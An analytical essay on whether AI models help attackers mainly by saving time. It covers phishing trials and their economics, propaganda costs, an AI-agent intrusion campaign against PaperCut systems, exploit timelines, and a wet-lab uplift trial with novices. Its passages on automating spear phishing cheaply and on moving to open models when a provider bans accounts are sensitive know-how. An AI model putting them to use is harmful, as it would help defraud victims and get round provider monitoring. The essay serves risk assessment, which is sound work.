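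Charles River Analytics, a contractor describing its own product, claims its work demonstrated that defenders can thwart attackers in this way. "Thwart" has a narrow meaning here, because researchers running a one-hour session can see a participant waste twenty minutes but not abandon a project after three months. Defences that depend on human boredom or frustration may also become less effective if attackers hand the repetitive work to AI agents.

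### Whether blocked offenders go elsewhere

Obstacles that make offenders give up on one crime do little good if the offenders just move to other targets. Criminologists call this shift displacement, and it is a standard objection to situational crime prevention, an approach developed by Ronald Clarke. One of Clarke's main principles is to increase the effort a crime requires, for example by fitting better locks.

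Guerette and Bowers tested the objection in 2009 by reviewing evaluations of situational measures. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American organisation that publishes guidance for police, 102 of the evaluations allowed some check for displacement, and they contained 574 checks. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the checks and the opposite, a fall in crimes that the measure hadn't directly targeted, in 27%. The Center adds that when displacement did happen, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime.

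The 26% figure is a share of checks. Nobody followed individual offenders, so it doesn't show how many of those who were blocked went elsewhere. Two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center treats the totals as only a general guide. An evaluation can also miss offenders who moved to a place or type of crime it didn't measure. Even so, if displacement usually cancelled out the benefits, it should have shown up much more often.

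The unexpected reductions suggest that people respond to how hard they think a crime is. On the Kirkholt housing estate in England, extra protection for some houses reduced burglary across the whole estate. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing attributes such cases to offenders knowing about new measures but overestimating how widely they apply. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, similarly point to offenders' uncertainty about the risk and their exaggerated belief that a crime is no longer worth the effort.

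Some people may never attempt an attack because they overestimate its difficulty, but they might start if they also overestimate what a chatbot can do. This would increase the number of attempts even if the chatbot were no help. An uplift trial can't detect this effect, because the researchers recruit the participants and tell them when to begin.

The crime-prevention evidence supports the general claim that extra effort stops some would-be offenders, but it applies less well to weapons. The evaluations mostly concern common crimes such as burglary, where an offender can decide in minutes and often has little invested in a particular target. They also show people declining to start, whereas the completion formulas describe people who start and then stop.

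Displacement can even be desirable when the original plan was catastrophic. Criminologists would count a switch from a biological weapon to a bomb as displacement, but the bomb would probably kill far fewer people.

### Groups that kept working on weapons

The best-known case of persistence is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Richard Danzig and colleagues reconstructed its weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), partly from interviews with imprisoned members. The group began working on biological weapons in 1990. Over the next few years it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, and as far as anyone knows, none of these attempts killed anyone. Neither these failures nor accidents in its laboratories stopped the work.

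Difficulty changed which weapon Aum used but didn't reduce its willingness to kill. As the biological work failed, the leaders put more effort into chemical weapons, which the group found easier to make, and in 1994 it killed people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto. But it didn't give up on biology, and days before the subway attack, members made another failed attempt with botulinum toxin.

Aum's persistence is strong evidence against the idea that repeated failure makes everyone quit. Its implications for other attackers are less clear. Aum had money, land, trained scientists and a leader its members believed was divinely inspired. It also killed dissenters, so a discouraged scientist couldn't safely resign, whereas someone working alone can stop at any time without answering to anyone.

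Aum's leaders showed no sign of giving up. The group's work ended because the police raided its premises after the subway attack. Outside intervention limits the time a group like this has, so a faster programme might have achieved more before the raids.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied government programmes as well as Aum in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that money, equipment and written instructions are not enough to make a biological weapon. Much of the necessary skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by working alongside experienced colleagues and can't fully put into words. How an organisation is run determines whether that knowledge spreads. Secrecy, for example, can keep teams from learning from one another, and leaders who demand quick results can discourage scientists from admitting problems.

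Her cases help explain why programmes with large budgets often achieved less than outsiders feared. But they are not cases of attrition, because governments kept paying scientists through long periods of disappointing results, and some programmes ended for political or military reasons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and Iraq's ended after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

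A patient person can get through a tedious task, but someone who lacks the tacit knowledge a task requires, and can't acquire it, may work for years without success. If a chatbot speeds up the reading and planning but can't convey that knowledge, this person will still fail after spending less time on preparation. It is hard for an observer to tell which barrier stopped someone, because a person who quits after six failures may have run out of patience or may have lacked the necessary knowledge all along.

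Most terrorist attacks involve guns or explosives, which fits the idea that difficulty steers people towards simpler weapons. But most groups probably chose a familiar weapon at the outset, so the pattern doesn't show that many tried something harder and then gave up. Aum is one of the few groups whose switch between weapons researchers can trace in detail, and it switched to sarin, which is itself very hard to make.

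### People who leave no record

Researchers who talk to active offenders will tend to underestimate attrition. Suppose that 100 people join a criminal forum every month, of whom 90 leave after one month and 10 stay for two years. At any given time, the forum has 90 short-term members and 240 long-term ones. Someone who interviews members at random will find that about 73% are long-term members, although only 10% of the people who join stay that long.

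Counting every member who stops posting as someone who gave up could instead overestimate attrition. Some may have moved to a private channel, gone to prison or become too successful to need the forum.

The first problem is worse in the record of weapons programmes. Aum became famous because it persisted long enough to kill people. A group that found the work too hard and soon disbanded would probably have left no trace. The data on terrorist organisations that Yin and colleagues used have the same gap, because they include only groups that carried out an attack. One famous case of persistence is therefore consistent with nearly everyone who tried having given up, and also with hardly anyone having tried.

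The evidence that effort and tedium reduce crime is fairly strong for offenders with little commitment. It comes from different kinds of research on different crimes, and the displacement reviews answer the most obvious objection, that offenders simply commit other crimes instead. For the rare people who might cause a catastrophe, the evidence is limited to one well-documented group and a small number of government programmes, nearly all of which kept going when the work went badly.

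If a model halves the length of a task, the number of people who finish it could therefore rise by anywhere from 5%, the figure calculated earlier for very patient people, to 75%, the figure for impatient ones. The forum members and burglars look more like the impatient group, and Aum looks more like the very patient one. No study has yet shown which group a lone attacker with a chatbot would resemble.

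## More attempts per attacker, and less time for defenders to respond

Saving time could add to the harm even if every attacker were as persistent as Aum and a model made no single attempt more likely to succeed. A faster attacker can make more attempts and is more likely to finish before anyone intervenes. Most of the evidence comes from computer crime, where attackers repeat the same work many times and investigators can often tell to the minute when each step happened.

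### Victims per hour of work

The number of victims an attacker can expect is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. The number of attempts depends on how long each one takes, so

expected victims = (hours available ÷ hours per attempt) × success rate

Halving the hours per attempt doubles the expected number of victims, just as doubling the success rate would, but an accuracy comparison would show only the change in success rate. Clymer and colleagues' model of expected harm also multiplies by the number of attempts, but it holds that number fixed when an assistant saves time.

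Researchers have measured both parts of the formula for phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click a link or hand over a password. In 2023, IBM's security team, X-Force, sent a phishing email written by its own specialists to half of a healthcare company's roughly 1,600 employees and one written by ChatGPT to the rest. According to Axios' *ChatGPT-written phishing emails are already scary good* (2023), 14% clicked on the human email and 11% on ChatGPT's. The team reported on IBM's site Security Intelligence that ChatGPT's email took five minutes and five prompts to write, while the team usually takes about 16 hours.

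ChatGPT's email took five minutes to write, compared with the team's usual 16 hours, so it drew about 150 times as many clicks per hour of writing despite its lower click rate. An attacker could not expect 150 times as many victims, because the 16 hours was not measured in the test, the five minutes excluded developing the prompts, and neither figure included setting up the servers and accounts. If setup took eight hours (an invented figure), a campaign would shrink from 24 hours to just over eight, and the attacker could run about three times as many in the same time. Employees also reported ChatGPT's email as suspicious more often, which could cut a real campaign short.

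A trial the following year automated the research on each target as well as the writing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, randomly assigned 101 people to four kinds of email. Ordinary phishing emails drew clicks from 12% of recipients, an expert's emails from 54%, fully automated emails from 54%, and automated emails that a person had checked from 56%. To measure the time saved, the researchers did the AI tool's work by hand for four targets. This took about 34 minutes per target, compared with under three minutes to check and correct the tool's work.

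| Method | Working time per target | Targets in a 40-hour week | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 33 min 37 s | 71 | 39 |
| AI with a human check | 2 min 41 s | 894 | 501 |

Full automation takes no working time per target, so the formula no longer applies and money limits the number of messages instead. The researchers estimate that each message costs five cents, including one cent for web addresses that spam filters haven't yet blocked. At that rate, $100 would pay for 2,000 messages, which would get about 1,080 clicks.

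The gain is less certain than the table suggests. The expert in the trial wrote one message about interdisciplinary research and sent it to the whole group of about 25, rather than spending 34 minutes on each person. If that message took half an hour (the figure in the paper's economic model), the expert spent little more than a minute per target. Heiding and colleagues expect such a message to fail with larger and more varied groups, where automation would save the most time. Nobody measured the click rate for messages that took 34 minutes each. With only about 25 people per group, the equal click rates are also compatible with a true difference of up to 28 percentage points in either direction.

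Both trials used models that are long out of date, and newer research hasn't always measured clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate how suspicious they found AI-written messages, and compared the ratings with those for real phishing emails. Testing the messages on their intended targets would have raised "substantial ethical concerns". Such ratings show how plausible a message looks to a study participant, but they can't be used as the success rate in the formula.

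### When an attack becomes worth the effort

Faster work also changes which people are worth attacking. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why so few internet users came to harm when so many neglected basic precautions. His answer was that attackers have to cover their costs. He distinguished scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which require effort for each person. Threatpost's report on his talk, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, gives the example of mass email, where sending ten million messages costs hardly more than sending five million once the equipment is in place. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so each must be worth much more than average, and the attacker must be able to identify them.

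*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of passwords based on a dog's name. An attacker who knew the name would sometimes get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts were worth.

AI may make some targeted attacks scalable. A person who spends 34 minutes researching and writing to each target would need about 280 years of full-time work to reach a million people. At the four cents per message that Heiding and colleagues paid for their models, a million AI-written messages would cost $40,000.

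Heiding and colleagues calculated when phishing pays. A message is worth sending if

chance of a click × chance that a click brings in money × payoff > hourly wage × hours spent + other costs

The calculation uses a payoff of $136 and a middle estimate of 2.35% for the chance that a click brings in money. With the expert's click rate of 54%, a message brings in about $1.73 on average. Half an hour's work costs $2.74 at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, so the expert would make about a dollar less per message than in an ordinary job. An automated message brings in almost the same amount but costs only 14 cents, including a minute of working time, leaving $1.58 in profit. At the Russian wage, a message pays only if it takes less than about 19 minutes. At the average American wage, the limit is three minutes.

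A comparison of click rates would therefore show no uplift, even though automation had turned a losing business into a profitable one. The amounts are uncertain because the assumed chance of making money from a click comes from legitimate online marketing. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into cash. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool would cost about $16,000, which an attacker would recover after roughly 10,000 targets on the middle estimate.

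The new victims would mostly be people who weren't worth the effort of attacking before. Anyone valuable enough to justify weeks of manual work was already a target, so saving the attacker half an hour changes that person's risk little. Heiding and colleagues mention the 2016 attack on John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, as a case where full automation might not be the best choice.

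Musser (2023) applied similar reasoning to social media propaganda in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. He estimated from reported pay and quotas at Russian operations that a post written by a person cost about 44 cents on average. With a model, the person reviews drafts instead of writing them. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing, each draft costs about 9 cents to check, plus a cent or so to run the model. Each usable post then costs about 20 cents if half the drafts are usable, but 49 cents if only one in five is, which is more than a post written without the model.

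Across the review speeds Musser considered, a model began to save money once about a quarter of its drafts were usable. If three-quarters were usable, an operator could save more than $3 million on ten million posts, or about two-thirds of the cost of writing them. Musser stresses that writing is only part of an operation, and that maintaining fake accounts may cost more. If writing made up a quarter of the budget, cutting that cost by two-thirds would reduce total costs by a sixth, enough to pay for 20% more posts.

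Musser also estimated what it would cost a propagandist if the company running the model banned accounts it caught. He assumed that each ban would waste between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. A company that detected one output in ten would eliminate the savings. As on the criminal forums, friction at one supplier matters much less when there is another. If the propagandist could switch to an open model that was 90% as good, monitoring could add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign.

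### What limits volume

Victims increase more slowly than attempts, because something else soon becomes the bottleneck. In phishing, the first bottleneck is spam filters. Heiding and colleagues had to send their messages in batches of ten to avoid them. They also found that a language model could make a good filter, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing messages. If a filter stopped that share in practice, the 501 weekly clicks in the table would fall to about 14. But it would also stop messages written by hand, so the AI user could keep much of the relative advantage. The test included only 18 legitimate emails, far too few to show that ordinary mail would get through.

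Recipients' attention is limited too. Only 60 of the 101 people in the trial clicked or claimed their gift within a week. Few of those who click give the attacker anything of value. At the middle estimate of 2.35%, 501 clicks lead to about 12 payouts, and each may take further work to collect.

Recent data suggests that defences can outweigh the effect of making messages easier to produce. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Email phishing was the way in for 6% of them, a drop that Kutscher attributes to better automated controls. Voice phishing, in which attackers talk to their victims, had risen to 11%. This would be strange if the effort of writing messages had been what held attackers back. But these figures are shares of break-ins at organisations, and the number of email attacks could have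 grown while their share fell. Fraud against individuals may also follow quite a different pattern.

An attacker using AI agents can break into more systems than they can exploit, as happened in a campaign against users of PaperCut, a program for managing office printers. GreyNoise, a company that records attacks with a network of decoy sensors, followed the campaign in August and September 2026. One attacker directed hundreds of AI agents running on a DeepSeek model, and the agents broke into at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 identified organisations. They collected login credentials from 280 of the systems but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. The attacker hadn't followed up on every break-in right away, so at least part of the shortfall came from the attacker's limited attention.

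For someone planning mass murder, the expected number of successes matters less than the chance of at least one. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, seven attempts give about a 30% chance of at least one success. A biological attack may allow far fewer attempts than phishing, because materials run out and each failure may attract attention. But even a few extra attempts could matter a great deal when a single success is catastrophic.

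### Finishing before anyone responds

Defenders often can't make an attack impossible, but they may be able to stop it partway. The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed this as a rule he calls time-based security:

*P* > *D* + *R*

*P* is how long the protection lasts, *D* is how long it takes to detect the attack, and *R* is how long it takes to respond. In his example, a jewellery shop's alarm detects a break-in within a second and the police arrive two minutes later. The window protects the jewels only if the robbers need more than 121 seconds to break through it.

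Suppose a break-in at a company takes ten hours from first entry to data theft. The company needs four hours to notice and three more to shut the intruder out, so it stops the attack with three hours to spare. If a model halves the attack time to five hours, the intruder leaves with the data two hours before the company can shut them out. The attacker has learned nothing new and would have been willing to work all ten hours.

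Halving the time changes the outcome only for attacks that used to take between 7 and 14 hours. An attack that used to take 20 hours still fails, because ten hours is more than seven, and one that took six hours was already succeeding.

Real response times vary, so the change is less abrupt than this. If the company's total response time is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 12 hours, the ten-hour attack succeeds 20% of the time and the five-hour attack 70%. Shortening a secret weapons project also makes it less likely to be discovered. If the police have a 5% chance of uncovering it each month, a 12-month project has a 54% chance of finishing undetected and a 6-month project has a 74% chance.

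Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* reports a real case described by Symantec's Dick O'Brien. In September 2026, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure, working independently once they were inside. Detection took 19 minutes, the response began 19 hours later, and containment took another nine hours. Instant detection would have shortened the total by about 1%.

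In the PaperCut campaign, by comparison, the agents took between five and 144 minutes to gain full control when they succeeded. A defender who needed 28 hours would have been too late to stop even the slowest of those takeovers. The two attacks had different targets and aims, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Attackers also get faster for reasons unrelated to AI. Criminals who break into networks often pass their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. According to Kutscher, the median delay before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He attributes the drop to closer cooperation, with the first group increasingly installing the second group's software during the break-in.

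Speed matters less to an intruder who can stay hidden. Mandiant reported that the median time between a break-in and its discovery rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025, and was 122 days for espionage. A spy who expects to go unnoticed for four months gains little from finishing an afternoon's work in an hour, but would gain more from a model that helped them stay hidden.

### From disclosure to exploitation

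A different race begins when a software maker announces a flaw and releases a patch. Customers have to install the patch, while attackers study it to work out how to exploit systems that don't have it yet. AI can speed up the attackers' work.

Several organisations track how long attackers take to exploit flaws, but they measure different intervals. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures for the average time between a patch and the first exploitation. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time from when a flaw is published to when it appears on a list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Infosecurity Magazine quotes estimates by the Zero Day Clock, an online dashboard.

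| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google, average | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025, estimated) |
| Rapid7, median | 8.5 days (2024) | 5.0 days (2025) |
| Rapid7, average | 61.0 days (2024) | 28.5 days (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock, average | One week (2025) | One day (2026) |

All of these figures fell, but none isolates the effect of AI. A few extreme cases can make an average negative even when most exploitation began after a patch existed. If attackers exploit three flaws 5, 10 and 15 days after the patch and a fourth 60 days before it, the average is −7.5 days, although defenders had at least five days to deal with three of the four. Faster study of patches also can't explain attacks that began before a patch existed. Rapid7's figures would also fall if CISA updated its list faster. The Zero Day Clock's forecast of one minute for 2027 is an extrapolation from a trend.

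Google's data for 2026 point more directly to a rise in attacks on flaws that were already public. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attacks on flaws without a patch rose from about 8 a month to 11. Subtracting those leaves about three already-disclosed flaws exploited per month in 2025 and between six and seven in 2026. Google's researchers say it is "possible" that attackers find it easier or more efficient to use AI for this work, but the evidence is a correlation. Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

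PaperCut published its advisory on 27 August 2026. Four days later, an attacker using AI agents started with an empty workspace and broke into a real victim's system in just under four hours. The main campaign started the next morning and reached 11 organisations in its first 26 seconds. GreyNoise concludes that language models let attackers work faster and at greater scale. Its record of the agents' work is stronger evidence of AI's role than any average, but there is no control group, so we can't tell how long the same attacker would have taken without the agents.

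Attackers may no longer even need a patch to work from. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw when he had only a rough idea of what it was. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret among a small group while they prepare a fix. If a rumour is enough for an attacker, this secrecy protects users less than it used to. However, this is one developer's experience, and he already knew that a flaw existed.

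Investigators of earlier break-ins attributed less to AI. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and blames most of them on ordinary human and organisational failures. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way for attackers to get in. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers attributed this more to slow patching than to AI. But Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the study covers incidents only up to October 2025, ten months before the PaperCut campaign.

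### Whether defenders speed up too

Defenders can use the same models. If AI halves both times in the invented company example, the attack takes five hours and the response three and a half, so the company still responds in time. The outcome depends on which side gains more speed, and measuring attackers alone doesn't show that.

AI has made defenders faster at finding flaws. In Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations searched software with Anthropic's Mythos model. TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, an opinion piece by the head of a security company, says they reportedly found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. But systems stay vulnerable until the people who run the software install a fix, and once the fix is published, attackers can try to exploit the flaw before they do. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust,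 and Google saw attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure.

SecurityWeek, citing Verizon's study, reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025. Organisations patched 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before, while the median organisation had 50% more of them to patch. These figures suggest that defenders patched about as many of these flaws as before. An organisation that patched 38 of 100 in 2024 would have patched 39 of 150 in 2025.

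*Security Stagflation*, from the American non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes this problem too, with reports of flaws rising while the capacity to fix them stays the same. It adds that some programmes that collect these reports have shut down because they couldn't handle the backlog. The bottleneck is testing and installing patches, which often has to wait for a meeting or a scheduled shutdown. AI may eventually speed up that work, but Verizon's figures end in 2025, so they can't show whether it has started to.

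Organisations can still protect a vulnerable program during a 43-day patching time by disconnecting it from the internet or limiting what an intruder can reach. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* recommends agreeing on such restrictions in advance, so that nobody has to debate them during an attack. A faster human response may not be enough on its own. If the Dutch institute had begun its response after one hour instead of 19, it would still have needed more than ten hours in total, over four times as long as the slowest PaperCut takeover. Automatic barriers work without a human response, and a web firewall stopped the agents in at least one case in that campaign.

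## The eight-week laboratory trial of 2025

Active Site, a research non-profit formerly known as Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues recorded when each novice first succeeded at each laboratory task and how many attempts it took. Investigators can time attacks on computers from the computers' logs, but nobody has such records of people trying to make biological weapons, and this trial is the nearest substitute.

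The trial found no uplift on its endpoint, but participants with models succeeded sooner at two of the five tasks. At one of these, the groups' final success rates were nearly the same. The evidence for a time saving is weak because the time comparisons were exploratory and the main measure of time mixes speed with success.

### The participants and their tasks

Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates. Half were in biological sciences, and about a third were in other sciences, engineering or mathematics. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

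Participants came in five days a week for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, and the rules barred them from studying the tasks at home. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment. The model group began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days.

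The first task, micropipetting, was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately. In cell culture, participants had to keep human cells alive and growing through three consecutive transfers. In molecular cloning, they assembled pieces of DNA into two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. In virus production, they used cells to make a virus that doesn't cause disease. In the last task, RNA quantification, they measured the amount of RNA in a sample. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the trial's endpoint was success at all three.

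Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose a method, work out how to use the equipment, and find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but virus production was open only to those who had succeeded at cell culture. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, so the trial did not measure the time a real attacker would spend getting them.

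### Success rates

| Task | Succeeded with models (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | One-sided *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks (endpoint) | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.759 |

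The analysis was one-sided, so it tested only for an advantage to the model group. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce an endpoint result at least this favourable to the model group about 76% of the time.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer participants succeeded, and the researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

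The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates on this endpoint runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI models might have cut success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. To get a more sensitive estimate, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says the data give "some confidence there was not a large effect".

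That result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report on a survey of 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

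After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters re-estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat trial in which 25% of the group with models and 5% of the group without them succeeded. Parry and colleagues describe no scenario in which the success rates are equal but the model group finishes sooner, so their survey doesn't measure how much saved time would worry the forecasters.

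### Timing people who may never succeed

Some participants never finished, so comparing average times only among those who did would be misleading. A group would look faster if its slower members all failed than if they eventually succeeded, because late finishes raise the average.

Hong and colleagues dealt with this by drawing Kaplan-Meier curves, which *Survival Analysis Using R* lists among the most common methods for this kind of data in clinical trials. The curve shows the estimated share of people who have succeeded by each day. For example, ten people start a task and two succeed on day 10, leaving 80% without success. One of the other eight drops out on day 15. On day 20, one of the remaining seven succeeds, so the estimated share without success falls by a seventh, from 80% to 68.6%.

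The curve therefore puts success at 31.4% by day 20, although only three of the ten people have succeeded. The estimate is above 30% because the method treats the person who dropped out as censored, which assumes they had the same chance of later success as those who stayed. That assumption would be wrong if the person had given up.

The median is the day the curve reaches 50%. For cell culture, this was day 31 for the group with models and day 45 for the internet-only group. The internet-only median came so late partly because only 55% of that group succeeded, and if a few more had failed, the group would have had no median.

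Hong and colleagues relied more on the *restricted mean survival time*, the average number of days people went without succeeding, up to a cut-off. ("Survival" comes from medical trials, where the event is often death.) For cell culture, the cut-off was day 53 and the averages were 33.29 days with models and 39.30 without. The claim that the model group succeeded about six days earlier comes from this difference. These are calendar days, so the difference amounts to about four sessions, or 17 hours in the laboratory.

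Anyone still in the trial who hadn't succeeded by the cut-off counts as 53 days, so a higher success rate lowers the average even if nobody works faster. In two invented groups of ten, everyone who succeeds does so on day 20, but seven people succeed in one group and five in the other:

group with seven successes: (7 × 20 + 3 × 53)/10 = 29.9 days

group with five successes: (5 × 20 + 5 × 53)/10 = 36.5 days

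The difference is 6.6 days, slightly more than in the real trial, and none of it is speed.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much of the real six-day difference came from faster work and how much from more people succeeding. If everyone who failed counts as 53 days, the people who succeeded took about 24 days on average with models and 28 without. If successful people in the internet-only group had been as fast as those with models, and the group's success rate had stayed at 55%, its average would have fallen by only about two days. Most of the six days therefore reflects the larger number of people who succeeded with models. The split is only approximate because the calculation ignores early dropouts and the people who succeeded in each group may not have been equally able.

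A *log-rank test* compares the whole curves. On each day that someone succeeds, it compares the number of successes in each group with the number expected if everyone still trying had the same chance. If 40 people in each group are still trying and six in total succeed that day, the expected number is three per group. The test adds up the differences over the trial. For cell culture, the one-sided *P* value was 0.012.

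Hong and colleagues classed the time comparisons as exploratory before they learned who was in which group. They planned one comparison for the endpoint and one for each task, though their list apparently left out micropipetting. They report no correction for testing several tasks. A simple correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with five tasks each result would need a *P* below 0.01. Cell culture (*P* = 0.012) and micropipetting (*P* = 0.016) both narrowly miss that threshold.

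### Speed or ability in cell culture

The difference in final success at cell culture was not quite statistically significant (one-sided *P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without (*P* = 0.025). But that comparison excludes 25 people after random assignment, so the remaining groups may differ in ways unrelated to models.

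Even if the difference is real, the trial's deadline makes it hard to tell whether the models made people faster or enabled more of them to succeed at all. If each group had a constant daily chance of success, median times of 31 and 45 days would imply success rates of 69% and 56% by day 53, almost exactly what the trial found. At the same pace, the internet-only group would have reached 69% about 24 days after the trial ended. On that reading, the models saved people time, and the deadline made the time savings look like a difference in ability.

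But perhaps many of the internet-only participants who failed would have failed however much time they had. If so, the models gave some people an ability they wouldn't otherwise have acquired. A match between two medians and two final percentages can't rule this out, and only a longer trial could.

If the difference was only in speed, the earlier formula for people who may quit gives a rough estimate of its effect. Among people who would work for 2 months on average before giving up, the share who finish cell culture would rise from 48% to 58%, an increase of about a fifth. The confidence intervals for the two medians overlap, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger.

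Some of the time saved probably came from making fewer mistakes. The median number of attempts needed to succeed was three with models and four without. Cells take time to grow between transfers, and success required three good transfers in a row, so one failed attempt could add several days.

The model group may also have had a head start on cell culture. Participants had to work on micropipetting first, so those who got through it sooner could start growing cells sooner, and time on both tasks was apparently measured from the start of the trial.

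By chance, the model group also had 12 people with a bachelor's degree, while the internet-only group had only three. This may not have mattered much, because prior biology experience didn't predict success at cell culture.

### Micropipetting

Micropipetting is the closest example of equal success with unequal effort. The success rate was 82% with models and 78% without. The median time to success was 2.04 days with models and 3.07 days without, and the median number of attempts was five with models and eight without. At the median, the model group saved about one four-hour session and three failed attempts.

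The one-sided log-rank test gave a *P* of 0.016. A two-sided test, which would also allow for an advantage to the internet-only group, would give roughly twice that, still below 0.05. But the 3.25-day difference in restricted means was not significant, with a confidence interval from about 10 days faster with models to nearly 4 days slower.

The two results can differ because the restricted mean gives heavy weight to people who never succeeded. A typical successful person adds two or three days to the total, while someone who never succeeded can add 53. Fourteen people in the model group and 17 in the internet-only group never succeeded, and this small difference accounts for about two of the 3.25 days. An average over 53 days is a poor way to detect a saving of one day. The log-rank test is better suited, but choosing it after seeing both results would be cherry-picking. In their text, Hong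 and colleagues report a significant time difference only for cell culture.

A rule change also makes the completion times harder to interpret. On the second day, after many participants had failed to meet the original standard for micropipetting, the researchers introduced a looser one that let people move on. Those who met it could still work towards the original standard but no longer had to. Some late successes may therefore reflect when people returned to the task rather than how long they had worked on it.

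The comparison of how many attempts people needed to succeed also has a weakness, because it presumably covers only those who did succeed. The paper reports no significant difference in attempts for any task other than cell culture.

If the day saved was real, its importance depends on how long an attacker would keep trying. If the medians are treated as constant rates, the share of people who get through micropipetting would rise from 61% to 70% among those who would persist for a week on average, and from 93% to 95% among those who would persist for two months.

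By the stricter definition of uplift, which requires a new ability, the result wouldn't count. Righetti, who was also an author of the trial, framed the question this way in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asking whether novices could use AI to do laboratory tasks "they could not otherwise perform". A similar saving at every step of a long project might still matter, but the trial gives little sign that the saving recurred.

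### The harder tasks

| Task | Cut-off (days) | Restricted mean with models | Restricted mean with internet only | Difference (95% interval) | Median attempts, with and without models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 53 | 11.3 | 14.5 | −3.3 (−10.2 to 3.7) | 5 and 8 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 33.3 | 39.3 | −6.0 (−11.1 to −1.0) | 3 and 4 |
| Molecular cloning | 44 | 42.2 | 41.8 | +0.4 (−1.5 to 2.3) | 2 and 2 |
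| Virus production | 39 | 35.6 | 37.0 | −1.4 (−4.0 to 1.2) | 2 and 2 |
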